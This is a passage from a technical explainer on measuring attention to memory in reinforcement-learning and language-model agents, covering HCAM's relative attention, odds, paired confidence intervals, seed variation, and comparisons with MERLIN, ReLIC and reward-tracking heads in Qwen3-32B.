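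If the agent's control run had the objects from learn 1 in view, subtracting it would remove whatever attention those objects attract. The comparison would then isolate the effect of the word, but it would not measure the agent's total retrieval of learn 1, whatever its cause.

### Measuring both chunks under both questions

The researcher should also measure the chunks from both learn phases in every run. In the following made-up example, two agents each receive a word from learn 1 in one copied run and a word from learn 2 in another.

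| Agent | Requested word | Weight on learn 1 | Weight on learn 2 | Learn 1 / learn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From learn 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 |
| A | From learn 2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | From learn 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 |
| B | From learn 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 |

Both agents give learn 1 twice as much weight when the word comes from learn 1 as when it comes from learn 2, so measuring the weight on learn 1 alone cannot tell them apart. Agent A shifts its attention to whichever phase contains the word. Agent B always gives learn 1 three times the weight of learn 2. When the word comes from learn 2, it gives less weight to both phases and more to other chunks.

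Dividing the two ratios for each agent gives 9 for agent A and 1 for agent B. A value above 1 is an interaction, meaning that the word's effect differs between the chunks. The division cancels any fixed preference for a chunk, because that preference multiplies the chunk's weight by the same factor under both questions. It also cancels competition from other chunks, which multiplies both chunks' weights by the same factor under a given question.

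One could compute the same figure from the 2021 data, using learn 1 and learn 3 in tests 3 and 4, but it would be hard to interpret. Learn 3 was one phase back in test 3 and four in test 4. An agent that favoured recent chunks would give learn 3 less weight in test 4, which could produce an interaction even if the word had no effect. Copied runs avoid this problem because every chunk has the same age under both questions.

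### Two words from the same phase

The researcher could also ask each copy for a different word from learn 1, say "dax" for one and "blicket" for the other, in a room with the three objects from that phase. The objects would be the same in both runs, but each copy would still need to know which one its word named.

The researcher would then have to look at the weights on single steps within the chunk, to see whether "dax" draws attention to the steps when the agent first read "This is a dax", and "blicket" to the steps when it read "This is a blicket". The lowest layer would be easiest to interpret, because each vector it stores comes from the image and words of a single step. In the higher layers, the stored vectors include information from neighbouring steps, so attention to one step may also retrieve a name the agent read a few steps earlier.

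## What do relative attention and confidence intervals add?

All these comparisons require measuring how strongly an agent attended to a chunk and judging whether two measurements differ by more than chance. Lampinen and colleagues used relative attention for the first and 95% confidence intervals for the second. Relative attention makes weights comparable as the memory grows, though not perfectly. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from running a limited number of super-episodes, not other uncertainty about how HCAM agents use their memory.

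### Why raw weights are hard to compare

If the memory holds N chunks, the average attention weight is 1/N, because the weights sum to 1. A chunk with weight w therefore has a relative attention of

r = w ÷ (1/N) = N · w

This is 0 if the chunk gets no weight, 1 if it gets an equal share and N if it gets all the weight.

Raw weights need this correction because every new chunk reduces the weight left for the old ones. If an agent fills 25 chunks at a steady rate over a super-episode, it has about 18 in the middle of test 3 and 24 in the middle of test 4. An agent that attended equally to all chunks would then give the first chunk a weight of 0.056 in test 3 and 0.042 in test 4. The raw weight would fall by 25% even though the agent had no preference in either test, while relative attention would stay at 1.

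A chunk that the agent favours also loses weight as the memory grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every item's softmax weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of items. The paper illustrates this with a small single-head attention model, which learned to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16. On larger sets, the head's weights moved closer to equal.

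*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives an exact formula for this decline when a head favours the item a fixed number of positions back. The formula implies that 1/w should rise roughly in a straight line with the number of other items. Trained models showed this pattern, with an R² (the share of variation explained by the line) between 0.91 and 0.94.

### How relative attention depends on the size of the memory

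The same kind of formula reveals a flaw in relative attention. Suppose the exponential of one chunk's softmax score is always a times that of each other chunk. The query never changes, and the chunk always stands out by the same factor. Its weight and relative attention are

w = a / (a + N − 1)

r = N · a / (a + N − 1)

| a | Weight, 30 chunks | Weight, 40 chunks | r, 30 chunks | r, 40 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
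| 1 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| 29 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

The size of the memory hardly affects relative attention when the preference is mild. When the preference is strong, a larger memory raises relative attention from 15.0 to 17.1 and lowers the raw weight from 0.50 to 0.43, and neither change is due to the query.

This happens because the average weight includes the chunk itself. A chunk with half of all the weight contributes half of the average it is compared with. As the memory grows, the chunk has less influence on the average, so r rises towards a. If a is below 1, r falls slightly instead. A larger memory therefore makes any preference the agent has look stronger.

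Test 4 comes after test 3, so it has more chunks. If the first chunk of learn 1 dominates its layer, that chunk's relative attention will be higher in test 4 even with the same query, which favours the published finding.

This bias is probably small in the 2021 averages, which can hardly have exceeded two or three. A chunk with a relative attention of 2 among 24 chunks would have had 1.97 among 18 with the same preference for it. But an average of 2 could include some super-episodes with much higher values, where the bias is larger. A chunk with half of all the weight has a relative attention of 12 among 24 chunks, and the same preference would have given 10.4 among 18.

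A different chunk can cause a bigger problem if it keeps a high weight throughout the super-episode, as some did in the lower layers. Suppose such a chunk has an exponential of 26 in both tests, the first chunk of learn 1 has 4, and all the others have 1. With 18 chunks, the exponentials add up to 46, so learn 1 has a relative attention of 18 × 4 / 46, or 1.57. With 24 chunks, the total is 52 and the relative attention is 1.85. It rises even though no score has changed, because the dominant chunk raises the average weight less when there are more chunks to average over. A difference of 0.28 would be easy to see on a plot whose axis labels stop at 2.

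### Using the odds instead

One can remove the dependence on memory size in the simpler case by comparing the chunk with the average of the other chunks, leaving the chunk itself out:

odds = (N − 1) · w / (1 − w)

If the chunk's exponential is a times that of each other chunk, this ratio equals a for any N. In the last row of the table, it is 29 for both memory sizes. Readers can also calculate it from the relative attention r and the number of chunks N, as (N − 1) · r / (N − r). This conversion works only for single measurements, not for averages.

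Ecologists have had a similar problem measuring what animals prefer to eat. The forage ratio divides a food's share of the diet by its share of the food available. If each chunk counts as one of N equally common foods, relative attention is a forage ratio. The ratio can be at most 30 for a food that makes up a thirtieth of the supply, and at most 40 for one that makes up a fortieth. *Quantitative measurement of food selection* (Jacobs, 1974) proposed modified measures of preference that do not depend on a food's relative abundance.

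Using odds does not solve the problem of a different dominant chunk. In the example with exponentials of 26, 4 and 1, the odds for learn 1 still rise from 1.62 to 1.92. Dividing by the median weight works better because a single very large weight does not affect the median. This gives 4 in both tests, as would dividing by the weight on the chunk from learn 2.

The learn 2 chunk could also be used to check the measure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true effect to find. The agent needs nothing from learn 2 in test 3 or test 4, so relative attention to that chunk should stay about the same. If relative attention to learn 1 and learn 2 rises by the same factor, the rise does not show that the agent was looking for learn 1.

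All of this assumes an ordinary softmax, which HCAM uses. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) finds that models struggle to find a relevant document among very many because the softmax weights spread out, and examines ways to counter this. One multiplies the scores by log N, so that the best match stands out more as the number of documents grows. In an agent with that correction, the odds would rise with the size of the memory even if the query stayed the same. Another adds a learned constant to the softmax's denominator, so the weights no longer sum to 1 and N · w is no longer the weight divided by the average. Comparing relative attention across agents therefore requires first checking how each one computes its weights.

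### What an average can hide

Averaging over a test phase makes the result depend on how long the test lasts. Suppose relative attention to learn 1 is 6 for the first five steps of test 4, while the agent retrieves the name, and 1 afterwards. If the test takes 20 steps, the average is 2.25. If it takes 40 because the object is on the far side of the room, the average is 1.63, although the agent used its memory in the same way. Test 4 may well have taken longer than test 3, since the agent had never practised that kind of question. The averages would then understate the difference. Plotting relative attention at each step from the instruction onwards would avoid this problem.

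An average over super-episodes, like an average over heads, can hide a few extreme values. This problem is worse for odds because they have no upper limit, so a few super-episodes in which one chunk received nearly all the weight could determine the result. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is better. For example, odds of 4 in one super-episode and 0.25 in another are equally strong preferences in opposite directions. Their ordinary average is about 2.1, which looks like a preference for the chunk, but the average of their logarithms is 0, which corresponds to odds of 1, or no preference.

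### What the 95% intervals cover

A 95% confidence interval for an average usually extends about two standard errors to either side. The standard error is the standard deviation of the observations divided by the square root of their number. With 93 super-episodes and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 / √93, or about 0.21, so the interval extends about 0.41 to either side.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection of possible questions. Super-episodes fit this description well because the environment can produce an enormous number of them, with different objects, names and rooms. Lampinen and colleagues ran 100. If they had run the same trained agent on many new sets of super-episodes and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would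 have contained the agent's true average.

That true average covers only super-episodes that have four episodes, each with one distract phase, and in which the agent succeeds in test 4. Lampinen and colleagues also trained HCAM agents to remember dances and to find objects hidden in boxes, but they analysed attention only in the word-learning task. Running four times as many super-episodes would halve the width of the intervals, but they would still apply only to the same situations.

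### An interval for the difference

The question is whether attention to learn 1 was higher in test 4 than in test 3, so the most useful interval is one for the difference. In a paired analysis, one subtracts the test 3 value from the test 4 value in each super-episode, then calculates an interval for the average of the 93 differences.

It can be much more precise than treating the two tests as separate samples. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

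SE = √(SE₃² + SE₄² − 2 · ρ · SE₃ · SE₄)

where SE₃ and SE₄ are the standard errors for the two tests and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation is positive if super-episodes with high attention to learn 1 in test 3 also tend to have high attention to it in test 4. One would expect this in HCAM, because the agent had standing preferences for some chunks within a super-episode. Subtraction removes much of the variation that such preferences cause.

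In the following made-up example, relative attention averages 1.2 in test 3 and 1.7 in test 4. The standard deviation is 2 in each test, the correlation is 0.6 and there are 93 super-episodes.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tests treated as independent | 0.29 | 0.5 ± 0.58, or −0.08 to 1.08 |
| Tests paired | 0.19 | 0.5 ± 0.37, or 0.13 to 0.87 |

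The paired interval excludes zero and the unpaired interval does not, although both use the same data. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 232 super-episodes for each test to match the paired standard error.

*Confidence intervals for two sample means* (Pfister and Janczyk, 2013) shows the same thing with an invented study in which five people rate how much they like an experimenter before and after the experimenter puts on pheromones. The average rating rises from 4.2 to 6.2. If the ratings came from two separate groups, the interval for the difference would be 2 ± 2.40. But each person's rating rises by 1 to 3 points, so the paired interval is 2 ± 0.88.

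Lampinen and colleagues describe the intervals in their plot as 95% intervals across the 93 super-episodes and do not mention differences. They made their figures with seaborn, a plotting library that by default calculates a separate interval for each average, so each plotted interval is probably for one test rather than for the difference between the two. Pfister and Janczyk quote Cumming and Finch's warning that such intervals are "irrelevant for inferences about differences" when the data are paired.

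If two separate confidence intervals of the usual kind do not overlap, the interval for the paired difference must exclude zero, because the standard error of a paired difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors, whatever the correlation. The comparison is inconclusive only when the separate intervals overlap. In the example, they run from 0.79 to 1.61 and from 1.29 to 2.11, so they overlap even though the paired difference is clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) therefore recommends calculating an interval for the difference when separate intervals overlap.

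Lampinen and colleagues say attention was "significantly higher" in test 4 but do not name a statistical test. They may have used a paired t-test, as they did to compare agents elsewhere in the same appendix. The weights they saved would be enough to calculate the paired intervals.

Even a paired interval does not show how many super-episodes had the effect. If the difference were 6.6 in seven of the 93 super-episodes and zero in the other 86, the result would be 0.5 ± 0.36, almost the same as in the table, even though the agent had rarely shifted its attention. A scatter plot with one point per super-episode would show this. With test 3 values on the horizontal axis and test 4 values on the vertical axis, points above the diagonal are super-episodes in which attention was higher in test 4. *Within-subject confidence intervals for pairwise differences in scatter plots* describes how to draw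 the paired interval on such a plot, along the direction in which the two values differ.

### Why the time steps do not count separately

If each test phase lasted 20 steps, the 93 super-episodes would contain 1,860 measurements of attention in test 4. Treating these as independent observations when calculating the standard error would be a mistake. The agent sees nearly the same room from one step to the next and has the same instruction throughout, so its attention at one step largely predicts its attention at the next.

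The error can be large. If each pair of steps in a phase has a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, times the naive estimate, and the true standard error is 3.2 times the naive one. Miller found errors of this size in language-model tests with several related questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on one reading test but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on another, so the size of the correction depends on how closely related the grouped observations are.

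Lampinen and colleagues avoided this mistake by first averaging within each phase, so each super-episode counted once. Their sample size of 93 is therefore right for this agent.

Researchers who want to keep the individual steps can resample whole super-episodes, just as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. Alternatively, they can fit a mixed-effects model, which gives every super-episode its own offset from the overall average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the simple version of this model assumes the same degree of similarity within every group. That assumption would be doubtful here, since the agent might attend steadily in one super-episode and in short bursts in another.

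### One trained agent or several?

The appendix refers to "the agent" and does not report how many trained agents produced the 100 super-episodes. The main performance results are averages over three training runs, each with a different random start. If the attention analysis used the agent from only one of these runs, the intervals cannot show whether the other two agents have the same pattern.

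Scores differed between runs. The standard deviation of final test scores across the three runs of the corrected HCAM agent was 6.4 percentage points after four episodes without distract phases, and 8.0 points after two episodes with five distract phases each. Lampinen and colleagues also varied the learning rate and another training setting over a range their reviewers asked about. Only half of the HCAM agents in that comparison had learned the word-learning tasks well by five billion steps.

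Large differences between runs are common in reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, changing only the random seed. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. They point out that a confidence interval for the average does not show this variation, because the interval shrinks with more runs while the spread of the runs stays the same.

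Confidence intervals from a small number of runs can also be misleading. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with 95% intervals calculated by several methods from ten runs of one algorithm. Four of the intervals missed the average estimated from 250 runs.

Networks with similar scores can also work differently inside. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. The networks classified about equally well, but their intermediate and higher layers represented the images in substantially different ways.

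A study of attention in language models gives closer evidence. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers up to 50 times each from different random starts. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another copy. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell sharply as the text became longer.

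*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the preceding word or word piece emerged at nearly the same point in training in every copy of a model, but their position in the network varied considerably. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, notes that researchers who find a mechanism in one model typically do not know whether it exists in a copy trained from another seed.

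For HCAM, this suggests that the general finding is more likely than its details to hold in other runs. Any agent that passes test 4 must get the name from somewhere, and the external memory is the obvious place. But in another run the effect might appear in two layers instead of four, or the strong fixed preferences might be in a higher layer. An agent could also learn to rely more on its local attention window and less on the external memory.

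To draw conclusions about HCAM agents in general, a researcher has to treat each trained agent as one observation. Suppose three agents have average differences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 between the tests. Pooling their 279 super-episodes would give an interval of about 0.5 ± 0.21. An interval across the three agents is much wider, at 0.5 ± 0.99, because three observations give a poor estimate of how much agents vary. With so few runs, showing each agent's result separately is more informative. A clear difference in all three agents would be fairly good evidence, even if the interval across them were wide.

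### The seven failures

Leaving out the seven super-episodes in which the agent failed test 4 makes sense if the aim is to describe attention during successful recall, but the average then no longer describes what the agent usually does when it gets an old word.

Leaving out the seven failures could have raised the test 4 average only slightly, and it is unlikely to have created the difference between the tests. If the difference averages 0.5 across the 93 successes, it would have to average −6.6 across the seven failures to bring the overall average down to zero.

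Success is also an imperfect sign that the agent remembered, because a third of all guesses are right. If all seven failures were wrong guesses, probably three or four of the 93 successes were lucky ones, which is too few to matter much here. But for an agent that does little better than guessing, like the TransformerXL agent in the first version of the paper, most successes would be lucky guesses, and we would learn little about retrieval from its attention in those super-episodes.

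If the agent attends less to learn 1 when it fails, its attention at least predicts its success. But seven failures are too few for a precise comparison. With a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the difference between 93 successes and seven failures would be about ±1.6, so only a very large difference would be distinguishable from zero. A researcher could collect more failures by running more super-episodes or by adding distract phases to make the test harder, although a harder test may also change how the agent uses its memory.

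### Four layers, four comparisons

Testing four layers increases the chance that at least one result will look significant by accident. With four independent tests and a 5% false-positive risk in each, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. It grows quickly with more tests, which is a concern for studies that count how many of several hundred attention heads have significant results.

The usual remedy is to widen each interval. If the researcher divides the 5% risk by four, the paired interval in the made-up example grows from 0.5 ± 0.37 to 0.5 ± 0.47, which still excludes zero.

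The paper reports that attention was higher in all four layers. This claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it could be wrong only if a layer with no effect still passed its own test. A correction would have been needed if the paper had reported an effect in only one layer.

The four results are not independent, though, because they come from the same super-episodes and each layer receives the output of the one below. If the lowest layer retrieves something about learn 1, that information can become part of the next layer's query and draw its attention to the same chunk. The agreement between layers is some evidence that the result isn't a quirk of a single layer, but an unusual set of super-episodes or training run could affect all four.

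*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends reporting the size of an effect with its confidence interval instead of dividing results into significant and not significant. For HCAM, that would mean reporting four paired differences in log odds, one per layer, each with its interval. With 93 super-episodes, odds 1.1 times as high in test 4 and odds three times as high could both be significant, but they would describe very different agents.

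## What have attention analyses of other agents shown?

In several other agents with memory, the largest attention weights usually fell on experiences the agent could use. Much of the early evidence consists of single reads, with no comparison like the one between test 3 and test 4. Later studies compared relevant with irrelevant memories, or changed what the agent had to find while keeping its history the same.

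### Single reads at the right moment

In 2018, Wayne and colleagues trained MERLIN to play a card-matching game. Eight pairs of cards lie face down on a grid, and the agent turns over one card per step, after which the card flips back. It scores a point for turning over two matching cards in a row. In the one game they illustrate, MERLIN turned over a card at step 5 that matched an earlier one. Its attention went mainly to the memory row for the earlier card, and at step 6 it turned that card over.

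The read came just before the action that needed it, as expected if the agent was looking up the card's position. But by step 5 the agent had seen only a few cards, so a read that ignored the current card could have picked the right row by chance.

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar observation in the Reconstructive Memory Agent, a simplified relative of MERLIN. The agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then must pick the matching colour from four squares. At 15 steps per second, this choice begins at about step 525. In one episode, at step 526, one of the agent's three read heads concentrated its weight on the first few steps, when the agent was looking at the square.

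The square always comes at the start of an episode, though, so an agent that read its oldest memories when the last phase began would have the same attention weights and still solve the task.

In a harder version, the square hangs at a random place in two connected rooms, so the useful moment differs between episodes. Hung and colleagues plotted the agent's path through the rooms in one episode and coloured each point by the largest weight it later received. The weights were largest for moments when the agent faced the square. A preference for the oldest memories can't easily explain this, though the agent could be favouring striking sights.

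Another MERLIN task offers better evidence. The agent sees a random object in each arm of a T-shaped maze, then collects apples in a long corridor. Back in the maze, it finds a glass box containing one of the two objects and gets one chance to choose the arm where that object is. Wayne and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the correct arm from what MERLIN read from memory at this point, and it was almost always right. The classifier could only have guessed if the reads had not depended on the object in the box.

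### What MERLIN's three heads read

Wayne and colleagues also looked for patterns over many episodes. In their largest navigation task, MERLIN searches a maze of up to seven rooms for a goal. Each time it reaches the goal, the environment moves it to a random starting point and it has to find its way back. They recorded where the agent stood when it wrote each memory row, so they could translate attention weights into places.

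The three read heads in MERLIN's predictor specialised. One retrieved memories from just ahead of the agent, another retrieved memories from around the goal, and the third mostly retrieved memories from doorways on the way there. Wayne and colleagues found this division in all five agents they trained, testing each on the same 200 mazes. The specialisation is therefore not specific to one training run, whereas the HCAM result might be.

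The measurement is rougher than the description suggests. At each step, the analysis averaged the locations a head was reading from, weighted by attention, and calculated the distance from this average to the goal. A head that gave half its weight to the agent's current position and half to the goal would therefore seem to read from midway between them, even if it read nothing from there. The analysis also labelled the heads in each agent as far, middle or near according to this distance. Any three heads can be ordered this way, so the evidence is the size and consistency of the gaps between their distances.

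The agent also needed information about the goal in every phase of the task. A head that always favored memories formed just before a reward would read memories from around the goal in every maze.

Wayne and colleagues see "evidence of hierarchical goal-directed behaviour" in this division of labour. However, they trained these three heads to help predict observations and future reward, and blocked the training signal from the policy, the part of MERLIN that chooses actions. The heads may read from the route and the goal simply because predicting reward requires knowing how far away the goal is. The predictions can still affect actions, because the policy receives the predictor's description of the current situation.

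Two smaller analyses come closer to the comparison in HCAM. For one head in one episode, Wayne and colleagues mapped where the agent was when each memory row received the most weight. The agent was usually near the place where it had written that row. This compares the same row at different moments, so it shows that the weights change with the agent's situation. However, the map includes only the most active rows.

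The other analysis used a task with eight kinds of object, some of which add points and some of which subtract them. Once the agent has consumed all the good ones, the same eight reappear in new positions. In 50 episodes, Wayne and colleagues took the moment three steps before MERLIN consumed an object and found the memory row with the largest weight in any head. In the 15 steps after writing that row, the agent had consumed the same object more often than a different one. The analysis could easily have found the opposite. But the object was already in view, so MERLIN may have been matching by sight, as the HCAM agent may have done in test 4.

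### Read strength and Temporal Value Transport

Like MERLIN, the Reconstructive Memory Agent scores memories by cosine similarity and multiplies the scores by a sharpness factor, which Hung and colleagues call the read strength. Each head has its own read strength at every step, and the softmax covers only the 50 best matches. In the made-up example below, the best match has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 49 each have 0.5.

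| Read strength | Weight on the best row | Weight on each other row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |

The best row matches the query equally well in every line. Only the sharpness of the read differs.

The weights in every line would add up to 1 even if the memory held only apples, so their total cannot show whether the agent found anything useful. A researcher who looks only for the row with the largest weight will always find one, even at steps when the agent has no use for its memory.

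This matters for Temporal Value Transport, a training method that Hung and colleagues built on the agent's attention. In the harder colour-matching task, the agent has to learn that looking for the square was worthwhile, although the reward comes more than half a minute later, after many apples. When the agent reads a distant memory, the method gives the remembered moment a share of the reward that the agent now expects:

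extra reward at time t = 0.9 × w(t) × V

Here w(t) is the attention weight on the memory from time t, and V is the agent's prediction of future reward just after the read. If V is 10 and a moment has a weight of 0.3, that moment receives 2.7 points of extra reward. The method ignores moments less than 25 steps before the read.

Since the weights sum to 1, even a read spread thinly over many old memories would distribute about 0.9 × V in total. If this happened at every step of the episode, the agent would receive large rewards for irrelevant behaviour. Hung and colleagues therefore apply the method only when the read strength rises above 2, and then only at its peak. They also add a small training penalty for strengths above the threshold.

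With this method, the agent learned to seek out the square, while the same agent without the method wandered at random. This is indirect evidence about the attention weights, because if they had mostly marked irrelevant moments during training, the extra reward would have encouraged the wrong actions and the agent would probably not have learned the task.

A high read strength doesn't guarantee a good match. If all 50 rows match the query equally well, each gets a weight of 0.02 at any strength. Hung and colleagues warn that unnecessary reads can send reward to the wrong moments. The method did somewhat worse than the plain agent in some standard tasks that didn't need it.

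Another of their tasks shows that an agent may attend to a relevant memory without needing it to choose an action. The agent first has a chance to pick up a key, then collects apples, and finally faces a locked door. Its best action is to walk to the door whether or not it remembers taking the key. The trained agent still read memories from the first phase there, because they helped it predict whether it would get the reward. Attention recorded at the door would look like successful retrieval, and in a sense it would be, even though the agent didn't need those memories to act well.

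### Comparing relevant and irrelevant memories

*Complementary Structure-Learning Neural Networks for Relational Reasoning* (Russin, Zolfaghar et al., 2021) compared attention to many memories under the same query. Its network learned from correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning, but it reads its memory through the same kind of softmax.

The network stores comparisons of which person in a pair ranks higher in popularity or competence. It then has to compare two people from different groups whom it has never seen together. Certain people, called hubs, link the groups. For example, if stored comparisons rank Ann above the hub Ben and Ben above Cleo, the network can infer that Ann ranks above Cleo.

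Russin and colleagues counted a memory as relevant if it connected a suitable hub to one of the two people in the question. Their separate histograms of the weights on relevant and irrelevant memories showed that the relevant ones usually had the largest weights, though some had small ones. The network didn't need every relevant memory, because each question had two possible hubs. It answered every test question correctly, and each time, the memories in at least one of the two possible chains of comparisons were in the top 5% by weight.

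If both memories in a chain had to be in the top 5%, a random ranking would achieve this for one chain or the other only about once in 200 questions, so chance is not a serious explanation. A fixed preference for hubs might explain the result, because every relevant memory contained a hub, while many irrelevant ones did not. A network that always gave more weight to comparisons with hubs would therefore give more to relevant memories on average, whatever the question.

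A better comparison would use only memories with hubs. Each is relevant to some questions and irrelevant to others, so one could compare its attention weight in the two cases, as Lampinen and colleagues did with the first chunk.

### The same history with different requests

*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment close to copying an agent and changing only its instruction. The agent, also called ReLIC, searches simulated houses for small objects such as bowls and apples. It attends directly to its observations from all earlier episodes in the same house, which can cover thousands of steps, and has no separate memory module.

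The agent first completed 19 episodes in an unfamiliar house, a total of 2,455 steps. It then received one more observation, which named an object to find, and its attention weights were recorded. This last step was repeated for each type of object, with the same stored history every time. In the resulting pictures, one head attends to earlier moments when the requested object was in view, often in several places.

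This rules out many more alternative explanations than the comparison in HCAM does. If the added observations differed only in the object they named, the request must have caused the change in attention. But Elawady and colleagues show pictures of only some of the agent's 32 heads, chosen selectively, and don't count how often the weight went to the wrong object. The task also depends less on memory than finding a dax, which requires remembering a name from the current episode. Bowls look similar in every house, so this agent can learn in training which views match the request.

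Looking at all the heads, Elawady and colleagues found four patterns:

- Some attended only to the current episode.
- Some attended to earlier episodes as well.
- Some attended to the same items whatever the episode.
- Some put all their weight on a learned null item, which is not a memory at all.

The null item has a learned key, so it competes for weight like any memory, but its value is zero and adds nothing to the result. If it scores 4 and four real memories each score 0, the null item gets 54.6 / 58.6, or 93%, of the weight. The memories share the other 7%, so the head is almost switched off. Elawady and colleagues argue that without such an item, the softmax forces a head to read something even when nothing is useful, which adds noise. General research on attention sinks concerns the same problem.

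One head put all its weight on the null item during the first episode in a house and later shifted it to real observations. This would make sense if the head retrieves information from earlier episodes, since the first episode has none before it. HCAM has no null item, so its chunk weights cannot show this pattern.

The agent's behaviour also suggests that the earlier episodes helped. Its success rate rose from 23% in the first episode in a house to 43% after 15. A version trained without attention between episodes did not improve, but it was trained separately and may differ in other ways.

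### Counting heads that follow the reward

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) counted how many attention heads in the language model Qwen3-32B were associated with reward, rather than illustrating a few. The model writes a short passage, receives a numerical reward, and tries again with its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. Its parameters stay the same, so any improvement has to come from the prompt.

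For the attention analysis, each earlier attempt had a reward of either 1 or 10. Song and colleagues calculated the average attention to each attempt in every head of the last 32 layers and correlated it with the attempt's reward. The correlation was statistically significant in 597 of 2,048 heads (29.1%), compared with the 5% (about 102 heads) expected by chance. Some heads attended more to attempts with high rewards and others to those with low rewards.

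The heads, like HCAM's four layers, are not independent, which makes it harder to rule out chance as the explanation for the count of 597. If the successful attempts happened to come late in the prompt, for instance, every head that attends more to recent text could become significant at once. If the heads were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be only about 10, and 597 could not plausibly be chance.

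This dependence leaves the expected number at 102 but makes large deviations much more common. If ρ is the average correlation between heads in whether they pass the significance test, the standard deviation becomes

SD = √(2,048 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 2,047ρ))

If the correlation between heads is ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 141, so the count of 597 is still 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. If ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 245, and 597 is only two standard deviations above. The result therefore depends on how strongly the heads are correlated, which can't be determined from the count alone.

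A permutation test would show how surprising it is to find 597 significant heads. The test involves shuffling the rewards among the attempts many times, recalculating the correlations, and counting the significant heads each time. Shuffling breaks any link between reward and attention but keeps the dependence between heads. An association probably does exist, since 597 is a very large number.

Even then, the heads might not be responding to the reward. Successful attempts may be better written or come later in the prompt, and either could attract attention. One could isolate the effect of the number by giving the model the same prompt twice, with the 1s and 10s swapped the second time. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues set all the rewards to zero, and the model performed worse. The rewards evidently affected its answers, but this result does not identify which heads were responsible.

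### Memory agents in 2026

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps up to 32 recent steps in detail and summarizes everything older in four vectors. Every 32 steps, it rewrites the summary and clears the detailed record. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and door, so remembering where they were saves time.

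They compared attention to the summary with the share it would get if the agent attended equally to everything. Just after a rewrite, the agent can attend to four summary vectors and one recent step, so the summary's equal share is 80%. By the end of the segment, there are 32 recent steps and the equal share is 11%. Because this baseline changes so much within a segment, raw weights would be even more misleading here than in HCAM.

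Their other comparison was with an agent trained to return to the same starting summary after every segment. That summary contains no past experience, so attention to it indicates how much attention the four vectors receive for other reasons. Wang and colleagues also found that clearing the summary or blocking access to it removed its benefit, and that swapping in a summary from another task steered the agent towards that task. The summary therefore affects what the agent does, but each vector blends many experiences, so attention to the vectors cannot show which experience the agent retrieved.

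In language-model agents, more attention to memory does not necessarily mean better performance. *Harness the Memory* (2026) examines agents that retrieve stored text and add it to the prompt. As the agents retrieved more items, the model Qwen3-8B attended more to the retrieved text. On questions about long conversations, the retrieved text's share of attention rose from 0.05 to 0.66 and the answers improved. Attention also shifted towards the retrieved text in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but the success rate fell. With two simple retrieval methods, it fell below the 22.4% that the agent achieved without memory.

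The ALFWorld success rates were measured on a larger model than the attention weights were, so the two need not match exactly. Some of the shift would also happen without any preference for memory, because the prompt contains more retrieved text. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) addresses a similar problem by rescaling attention by prompt length, much as relative attention does, and checks the result by masking memories.

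### Which comparisons could have failed?

An analysis can test whether an agent's reads depend on the query only if a fixed preference for certain memories would have given a different result. The analyses of the card game and the read at step 526 have no control for such a preference. MERLIN's navigation heads appeared in five trained agents, but a fixed preference for rewarding moments could explain at least one of these heads. The table lists the more informative comparisons.

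| Agent or network | What the comparison varied | Main alternative that remains |
|---|---|---|
| MERLIN, T-shaped maze | Object in the glass box | The predictor may use the memory without the policy needing it |
| MERLIN, object values | Whether the memory concerned the object about to be consumed | Matching by sight |
| Russin and colleagues' network | Whether a memory was relevant to the question | Fixed preference for hubs |
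| ReLIC | Requested object, with the same history | Selected examples |
| Qwen3-32B | Reward attached to each attempt | Differences in quality or position |
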